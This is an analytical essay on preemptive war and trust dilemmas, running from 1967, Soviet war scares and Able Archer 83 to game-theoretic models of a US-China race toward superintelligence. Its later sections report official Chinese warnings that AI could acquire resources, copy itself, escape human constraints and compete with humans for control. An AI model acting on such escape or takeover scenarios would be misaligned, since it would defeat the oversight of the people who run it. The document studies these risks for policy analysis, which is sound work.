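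Before the 1967 crisis, Israeli intelligence had not expected Egypt to be ready for war for several years. Israel's generals were confident of winning, but expected much heavier losses if Egypt struck first. In late May, American officials told Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, that they saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack and that Israel would win in any case.

It is still disputed whether Nasser meant to attack. His army commander prepared an air strike for late May, but Nasser called it off. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's chief of staff, later said that the first divisions Nasser sent were too weak for an offensive and that both sides knew it. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployments had not proved that an attack was coming. Betts still thinks the circumstantial evidence was as good as such evidence ever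 gets, with the strait closed and Arab leaders making threats.

One plausible reading is that Nasser wanted a political victory without a war and expected the great powers to restrain Israel. By early June he seems to have realised that Israel would attack, and he chose to let it strike first so that he would not be blamed for starting the war. If so, he had overestimated how much pressure Israel's leaders would tolerate, and they may have misjudged his immediate plans.

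Betts gives two reasons why Israel could not wait. Its borders left it open to being cut apart by an Arab offensive, and it could match Arab numbers only by calling up reservists, whose prolonged absence from work would have ruined the economy. The first reason is the fear of being struck first, but the second would have applied even if Israel had been certain that Nasser was bluffing. In the basic game, mutual restraint is worth 1 and arming alone 0.5, so if the cost of staying mobilised uses up more than half the value of peace, a state does better to strike even a rival that it knows will not attack. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma without any change in what either side believes about the other.

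RAND treats Israel's 1967 strike as the classic preemptive attack, though Israel was not certain that an attack was coming. In October 1973 Israel held back when an attack was only hours away, so certainty about the threat evidently did not by itself determine whether it struck first.

### The KGB looks for a first strike

Many Soviet commanders in the early 1980s had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", especially preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, found the speech in Ukrainian KGB files. The KGB's search for warning signs became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

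In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in the West a list of things to watch, including blood banks, church leaders and the places where governments would shelter in a war. Headquarters warned them that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters can learn very little from reports that officers send whether or not they believe them, and if it takes the reports at face value, it will grow more afraid as more of them arrive. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a self-reinforcing cycle of this kind in a 1990 report.

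Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN could not have had this effect in 1983 because it was still a research project at a KGB institute. Its staff did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Many Warsaw Pact intelligence officers doubted that computers could do the job, and Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, called the project a burdensome waste of time.

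Both sides of the dispute quote the same East German file from October 1983, which records remarks by Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence. Miles cites his statement that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, while the National Security Archive cites his statement that some agents abroad already had to report every two weeks. Reporting had evidently begun before the computer system was finished, so the first statement does not refute the second.

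### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise, in early November, came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to deploy American missiles in Europe that Soviet leaders thought could reach Moscow within minutes.

The exercise also had new features, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), which summarises the Advisory Board's findings and other released records. Messages moved imaginary forces through several stages of alert, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In the larger series of manoeuvres that included Able Archer, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

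The Board called the Soviet reaction "unparalleled in scale". Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and from 4 to 10 November almost all flights except intelligence missions stopped. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and said that Washington may have put relations "on a hair trigger".

Records that the State Department released in February 2021 include a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, an American general who ran air force intelligence in Europe during the exercise. National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) describes the memorandum, in which Perroots reported that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*,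 wrote that fighter-bombers in East Germany were on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) disputes that inference. The passage it rests on describes some aircraft on alert with electronic jamming pods, and is too incomplete to prove that they carried nuclear weapons.

The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the State Department removed a 15-page appendix on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history. The Archive has published copies.

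Miles accepts that some Soviet units went on alert but denies that Soviet leaders feared an attack. An East German military overview, written before the exercise, described its script in detail and explained that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. The East Germans also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. A Soviet General Staff officer said that Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear communications and thought they would recognise a real order. Miles also sees the false alarm of 26 September 1983 as a test of whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. A Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, the officer on duty dismissed it, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

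Several pieces of evidence appear on both sides:

| Evidence | Reading as a war scare | Miles's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet alert | Units prepared to use nuclear weapons | It ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use |
| No mention in available Politburo minutes | Andropov, now Soviet leader, governed from his sickbed | His guards recalled no emergency visits, and the Politburo did meet over the airliner |
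| Recollections of General Yesin of the missile forces | His forces were on combat alert and could not fully rule out a strike | Commanders knew that it was an exercise |
| Andropov's 1981 remark that Washington was preparing for war but unwilling to start one | He added, "Maybe I am wrong" | He understood that American leaders did not want war |

Miles also points out that the Board interviewed American and British officials, so its report is good evidence of what they thought the Soviets believed, but much weaker evidence of what the Soviets did believe. The direct claim that Moscow suspected an attack under cover of the exercise comes mainly from Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram that no researcher has found. Testimony from Soviet officers is also imperfect, because few would want to admit that they had nearly panicked over an exercise.

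On the available evidence, Soviet leaders feared that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, but probably did not think one was starting during the exercise. Marshal Akhromeyev, then the deputy chief of the General Staff, said he had felt no immediate threat but had thought the United States might one day begin a war. Eight days after the exercise, Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's manoeuvres were getting harder to tell from a real deployment. An officer repeated this in a confidential military journal, but he was quoting his own minister, so the article adds little evidence. The National Security Archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

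A government can sincerely fear an attack and still be far from certain enough to strike. In the earlier illustration of catastrophic arsenals, peace was worth 10, launching a surprise attack −20, a simultaneous attack −21 and being surprised −22. With those payoffs, a government would have to be about 97% sure that its rival would attack to justify striking first. An alert does much less harm than a strike, so a small suspicion is enough to justify one.

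Each side's alert can lead the other to raise its own, as in Schelling's model of faulty warning. Perroots had advised against raising the American alert level in response to the Soviet alert. He later asked what might have happened if the United States had raised it, and Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes him as "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known the full extent of the Soviet alert.

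Suppose that a Soviet officer saw a 2% chance that the exercise hid an attack, and thought an American counter-alert was five times as likely if an attack was coming than if it was not. The counter-alert would have raised his estimate to about 9%, and another sign of the same strength would have raised it to about 34%. An officer who realised that the Americans were only reacting to the Soviet alert would have raised his estimate by less, but he could not have been sure that they had seen the alert.

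### What Washington thought Moscow feared

American officials disagreed about Soviet beliefs both then and afterwards. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board, quoted by Jones and colleagues, called it an "especially grave error" to assume that the Kremlin would believe in America's peaceful intentions because Americans did. Acheson and Connally made the same error in 1949. Some American officials suspected that the British were passing on Soviet fears to soften Reagan's policies.

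If Miles is right, the 1984 estimate was correct about the exercise, even if its reasoning was flawed. The CIA later became less certain, and acknowledged in a report quoted by the National Security Archive that its analysts did not know how much real fear there was or how far different parts of the Soviet security apparatus had used the war scare for their own ends.

In his diary for 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. He may have overrated their fear. In the worked example of the basic game, two states armed because each overrated the other's suspicion. Reagan instead looked for new channels to Moscow. He had time to correct the belief before anyone had to act on it, while the two states in the example had to choose at once. This suggests that overrating a rival's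 fear does harm mainly when the rival seems likely to act on it soon.

### War without a false belief

Most of the dispute over 1914, 1967 and 1983 concerns who misjudged whom. Fearon showed in 1995 that two states can also fight when neither has misjudged anything, because neither can make a binding promise about what it will do later.

One version depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and a war costs each side 0.15. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to either side. No division can give both sides that much, so at least one always does better by attacking, even though both know a war would cost them 0.3 in total. In general, a peaceful division exists only if a side's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it is struck first by no more than the two sides' combined costs.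 Here the difference is 0.4, and the combined costs are 0.3. If a war cost each side 0.25, an equal division would hold.

The other version depends on a shift in power. Suppose the territory yields 1 today and 1 later, and the winner of a war today keeps both. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance later, and a war costs each side 0.1. Fighting today is worth 1.3 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first yield of 1 today. Its rival could get 0.8 by fighting later, so it will leave the declining state no more than 0.2 then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining state attacks.

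Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1.35 in total and its rival 0.65, since war today is worth only 0.5 to the rival. But the deal requires the rival to hand over at least 0.35 later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. More information would not help, because each side already knows the other's strength, costs and aims exactly.

This argument fits the German fear of Russia in 1914 without assuming that Germany misjudged the Tsar. Russia could have been entirely peaceful that summer and still have driven harder bargains after 1917. Levy likewise connects preventive war to Fearon's commitment problem. The argument also fits Andropov's remark in 1981 that the Americans wanted enough military superiority to declare "checkmate" without a war. A Soviet leader who thought this could fear the new missiles without suspecting that an exercise was a disguised attack.

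Real governments are never as well informed as the ones in Fearon's model, though. A declining state has to forecast how strong its rival will become and what the rival will do with that strength, and these forecasts are often wrong. Betts can find no past preventive war that was clearly right, and mentions two that Americans considered but did not fight. In the early 1950s some officials and officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and Stalin died in 1953. In the 1960s others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, but by the early 1970s China was a tacit ally of the United States against the Soviet Union.

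## Models of an AI race between states

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in artificial intelligence is much like the declining state in Fearon's argument. It can try to take the lead first, attack the rival's programme, or trust the rival not to exploit its lead. Over the past decade, economists, philosophers and political scientists have built formal models of this choice, many of them with the United States and China in mind. Most concern superintelligence, AI that would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In these models, racing is a form of arming, and restraint means pausing or going slowly enough to make the technology safe.

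### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Beliefs about the rival matter most if the race is a stag hunt, and writers on AI disagree about whether it is. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call it a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ > 0 measures the intensity of the rivalry. They assume that making AI safer slows its progress. A country that slows down for safety then loses security whatever its rival does, so both end up with the lowest level of safety they will tolerate.

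Catalini and colleagues leave the harm from losing control of the AI out of the formula, arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one. Two racing countries are then worse off than two restrained ones only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is 0.5, each country gains 1 from its own progress and loses 0.5 from its rival's, so both are better off than if neither had raced. When ψ is below 1, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma only if governments worry enough about losing control that a mutual race looks worse to them than mutual restraint. If they worry so much that racing alone also looks worse than mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt.

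Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous even for the winner. Rivals would have reason to attack its programme. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and the very rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever did control it could overpower the institutions of their own country. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another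 name for the stag hunt.

In one paper's example, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should hold back unless it sees more than an 89% chance that the other will race, so even fairly unreliable verification could be enough. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, so it races. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%.

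The thresholds are so far apart because losing the race is only slightly worse than a mutual race in one example, and as bad as extinction in the other. Treating defeat as equal to extinction fits better with the premise that states put survival first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same ranking in a similar model but calls it unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Katzke and Futerman argue well that the race is a stag hunt if their premises are true, but less convincingly that rivals could easily trust each other enough to avoid racing.

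Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even a huge shared disaster would not stop a race. In this model, the first state to deploy the AI takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, and both states suffer the same disaster if it is not. Suppose the prize is worth 1, deployment costs 0.1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster is worth −10 to each state. Leading has an expected value of −1.3 and following −2. If a disaster is worth −100, the values are −19.3 and −20. Leading is better by 0.7 in both cases, because the disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive.

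Tan compares leading only with following, but if neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than leading or following. If mutual restraint is possible and two racing states are equally likely to deploy first, the game is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 79% for the smaller disaster and 98% for the larger one. In this version, a worse disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, as long as each state thinks the other might also hold back. Tan replies that once a race is under way, a rival's acceleration is "the default". Tan's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore largely about how to expect the rival to act.

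### Four kinds of race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single model can produce a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither. Two states each choose to race or pause. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 0 if a safe superintelligence built by the rival would be as good as one's own, and 1 if the loser gets nothing. *C* is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about how to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. In the formulas it works like luck, since a higher σ gives the weaker side a better chance.

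A state that pauses and wins has a perfectly safe AI. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts. If *s* is the state's own chance of avoiding disaster and *r* is its rival's, its payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Two equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races and σ is 0.1, it wins 82% of the time. The table applies the formula to equally capable states when the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1).

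| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | none, always race |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | none, always pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the next two are stag hunts. In the last row, a state pauses even if it is certain that its rival will race. Pausing still helps a little, because the state may win anyway, with a safe AI. In Tan's model, a state that holds back has no influence on the outcome, so it would never hold back against a rival that was sure to deploy.

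Roussel and colleagues call the four situations "worlds". In safe harmony, both states pause. In the trust world, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In preemption, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. The name "preemption" is a little misleading, because at least one state would race even if it knew its rival was pausing. The next table shows which values of *C* lead to each world as the gap widens, with *W* and σ unchanged.

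| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Trust determines the outcome only when the two states are nearly equal. Once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79%, no value of *C* makes both outcomes stable. A frontrunner with an 88% chance can pause and would probably still win. The laggard has little to lose by racing, and racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

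A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states are in the trust world when *C* is between 0.8 and 5.9, and in safe harmony above that. A larger role for luck has a similar effect, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. With σ at 0.2, safe harmony begins at a *C* of 2.2.

The model's "pause" describes slow, careful development better than an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, because one of two pausing states still wins, and with *W* at 1 the other gets nothing. If nobody built superintelligence, neither state would face defeat, so mutual restraint might be worth more than 0.5 to a state that feared defeat. In that case, the stag hunt would begin at a lower *C*.

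### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Roussel and colleagues take the trade-off between speed and safety from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that underlies much of this work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the 2016 model, in which several competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. This level is the chance that a competitor's AI avoids disaster if that competitor wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins. Enmity measures how much a competitor minds a rival's victory. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

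Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the laggard drops all safety and the leader uses its whole lead to reach a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. The laggard could still win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, but a win that unsafe would be worth less to it than letting its more careful rival win. For the bitterest rivals, with an enmity of 1, disaster is no worse than defeat in this model. In Roussel and colleagues' version, such rivals are in a stag hunt only if *C* is above 1, so the question of trust could hardly arise between them in the original model.

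*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how surely a small lead in performance wins the race, so luck matters less when decisiveness is higher. Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The paper compared three situations: neither state knows how capable it is, each knows only its own capability, or both states know both capabilities.

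The following example uses their formulas for a race without luck, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither state knows its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in the other two situations.

| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
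| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Two strong states that cannot see each other's progress both assume that they are probably ahead, so they take precautions. If they learn that they are nearly level, they drop almost all of those precautions to get in front. States that are far apart become more careful when they learn their positions, because the leader finds out that it has time for precautions and the laggard cannot catch up by cutting corners.

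Openness becomes the safer condition when luck plays a larger part in the race, because a slight lead no longer decides who wins and close rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens when decisiveness falls below about 6, or σ rises above about 0.17. They conclude that it is better for states to know each other's capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and worse near the end; a government, however, cannot easily tell when the change has happened.

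The historical cases illustrate these effects but do not really test them. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false belief can explain only the beginning of the build-up.

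Openness also matters when the sides can respond to each other during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can speed up or pause at any time, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed rate. If the danger is low, the companies can only race. If it is high, both hold back. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their progress for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

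In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to enforce an agreement. Information about a close rival may therefore be dangerous without an agreement but useful with one.

### When each side thinks the other is not afraid

All these models deal with what states know about a rival's capabilities, and much less with what the rival believes. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact that both states know, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar assumption about decisiveness. They mention that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if the state itself does not, but they do not model this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) does let competitors disagree about how expensive safety is, but assumes that each knows exactly what the others believe.

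*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from zero to almost 100%. Governments are unlikely to agree more closely, or to know each other's estimates.

Suppose two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model both put *C* at 5. Their trust threshold is 80%, so they could both pause without much confidence in each other. But each thinks the other puts *C* at 1. A state that puts it at 1 races whatever it expects its rival to do, so each is sure the other will race. Racing is worth −0.33 against a racing rival, and pausing is worth −0.43. Both therefore race and get −0.33 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both paused, and they run a 15% risk of a disaster that both wanted to avoid.

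A state can race without being certain that its rival is unworried. When *C* is 5, an 81% suspicion is enough, and when *C* is 2, about 22% is enough. Both states also race if each knows that the other is afraid but thinks that the other believes it to be unafraid, which is the false second-order belief of the basic game. These mistakes are harmless only if the fear is very strong. When *C* is 10, both states would pause even if each were sure that the other would race.

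This complicates the hopeful part of Roussel and colleagues' argument. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, which could make a moratorium rational. In the example above, both governments are already afraid enough, and an equal increase in fear on both sides would not help if neither noticed it in the other. If one of them really did put *C* at 1, the worried state would be right to expect a race, and avoiding the race would take evidence that changed its rival's mind about the danger.

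States may also agree that the technology is dangerous but disagree about who would handle it more safely. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chances of safety that the state assigns to the two AIs. Suppose each state in the earlier example gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. If the loss from a disaster is 10, the premium is 1, and the trust threshold falls from 79% to 60%. Both states can sincerely believe that their own AI is safer, though at least one must be wrong. The premium also grows with the loss from a disaster, so the government most worried about AI may be the most eager to deploy it first.

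*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does model distrust, again between two companies. Each would like to stop developing the technology if the other stopped too, but thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, much like a committed aggressor. With low trust, they race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

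Faster detection of a stop can make matters worse in this model, because it gives each company a reason to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the outcome where both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it. The companies start with the same degree of trust and both know this, so neither can mistake the other for more suspicious than it is.

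### Attacking the other side's programme

A state that thinks it will lose the race might try to stop its rival by force. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a serious danger. They argue that a state could build superintelligence without a significant risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how close it was, or thought they could still win. They call such an attack preemptive, although it would be preventive.

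Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that an attack is less likely than this suggests. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It may also be impossible to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading countries in AI are the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with the other over what looks like harmless research.

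Whether a government would attack its rival's AI programme depends heavily on how likely the attack is to succeed. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival's AI will leave it defenceless, and considers this as bad as nuclear war. If an attack had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, it would need more than a one-in-three chance of stopping the programme to be worth the risk. If the government saw only a 5% chance of ending up defenceless, it would not attack even if success were certain.

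These doubts apply mainly to the present. Rendall and colleagues allow that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself (an "intelligence explosion"). The government's estimate of the danger could then jump within months, leaving little time to find out what the rival intended.

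A government that expected such an attack would have good reason to hide its progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fear of being attacked could therefore speed up the race even if no attack came. An AI race could also lead to war indirectly. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the rivalry could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

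## What the rivals in AI say and believe about each other

In the models, whether two governments can both pause depends on how much each fears losing control of AI and on what each expects the other to do. American and Chinese officials said a lot about both in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and officials in both countries responded within days. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and again in Shenzhen in November.

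Statements like these are good evidence of what a government says it wants and fair evidence of what it thinks its rival wants. They rarely mention what the government thinks its rival believes about it.

### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese regulators put loss of control into an official text two years before Amodei's essay. In a safety framework from September 2024, they wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In September 2025 they added that its intelligence might first leap suddenly. A third version followed in September 2026, with a warning about a "self-accelerating trend", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under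 human control, and repeated this to Trump on 24 September and 19 November.

The strongest statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

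Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

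Most of the essay covers other topics. It lists dangers such as deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems, and it blames "individual countries" for reducing trust between the great powers by imposing export controls. It proposes rebuilding trust by starting with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster rescue. Kydd's work on reassurance suggests that this would reveal little about a state's intentions, because a state racing to superintelligence could share flood warnings without slowing down.

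Other senior Chinese officials rank the dangers differently. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI that put the Party's hold on power first. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes his fear of fake videos, foreign espionage and cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the examples of new threats. A government with these priorities might want tight control over AI at home and still want to develop it as fast as possible. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

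### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Specialists disagree about how much China is aiming for superintelligence. Thompson (2026) asked a dozen of them in September for *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan said that Xi sees AI as something to build into many industries, and that China's political leaders, unlike many Americans, do not judge every new development by whether it brings human-level AI closer. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a self-described outlier, thinks Chinese companies take that goal more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, say it is their aim.

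The companies and the government may want different things. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building human-level AI. Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI without yet believing in AI far beyond it. If so, they might race hard while seeing little of the danger that makes restraint attractive.

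*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) also reports that a growing number of people in Chinese media, policy and science worried about waste, jobs and exaggerated promises. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 Chinese policy has shifted back and forth between control and growth as the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position has changed. A Chinese preference for restraint in one year may therefore be poor evidence of its preference in the next.

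### What Washington says it wants

Trump has been much blunter about racing than Xi. In July 2025 he said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he said that critics of AI were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes this remark and his estimate that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half.

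Trump sounded different on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and said the problem was that "it may be too super". He said he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. On the same occasion he said he would keep pushing for more American data centres and wanted China to have only older chips.

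In Congress, the usual argument against a pause is that China would take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. But Beall (2025) had told a House committee on 25 June 2025 that this was a race of "humanity against time and our own creation", and that a superintelligence built by any nation under present conditions could be an existential crisis.

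In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear frontrunner should pause, even if its rival keeps racing, when it is worried enough about losing control of AI. So a president who is sure of a large lead and still refuses to slow down is probably not very worried about that risk. Trump's remark about things that won't happen fits this reading, and no reassurance from Beijing would change his view of the risk.

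Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a different reason. As Sheehan summarised it for Thompson, Bessent thinks a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. What each side expects to happen to the loser strongly affects how much trust it needs in order to pause. If two equal states in the same model think losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and that the loser gets nothing, each should race once it sees more than a 21% chance that the other will. That threshold rises to 58% if they think the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning.

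### What each side thinks the other wants

Americans who oppose a pause often argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson heard this argument so often that he set it out as a syllogism. Amodei shares some of this worry, writing in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He told CBS that China's possible refusal was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the idea that China won't slow down is one of the biggest misunderstandings in the subject.

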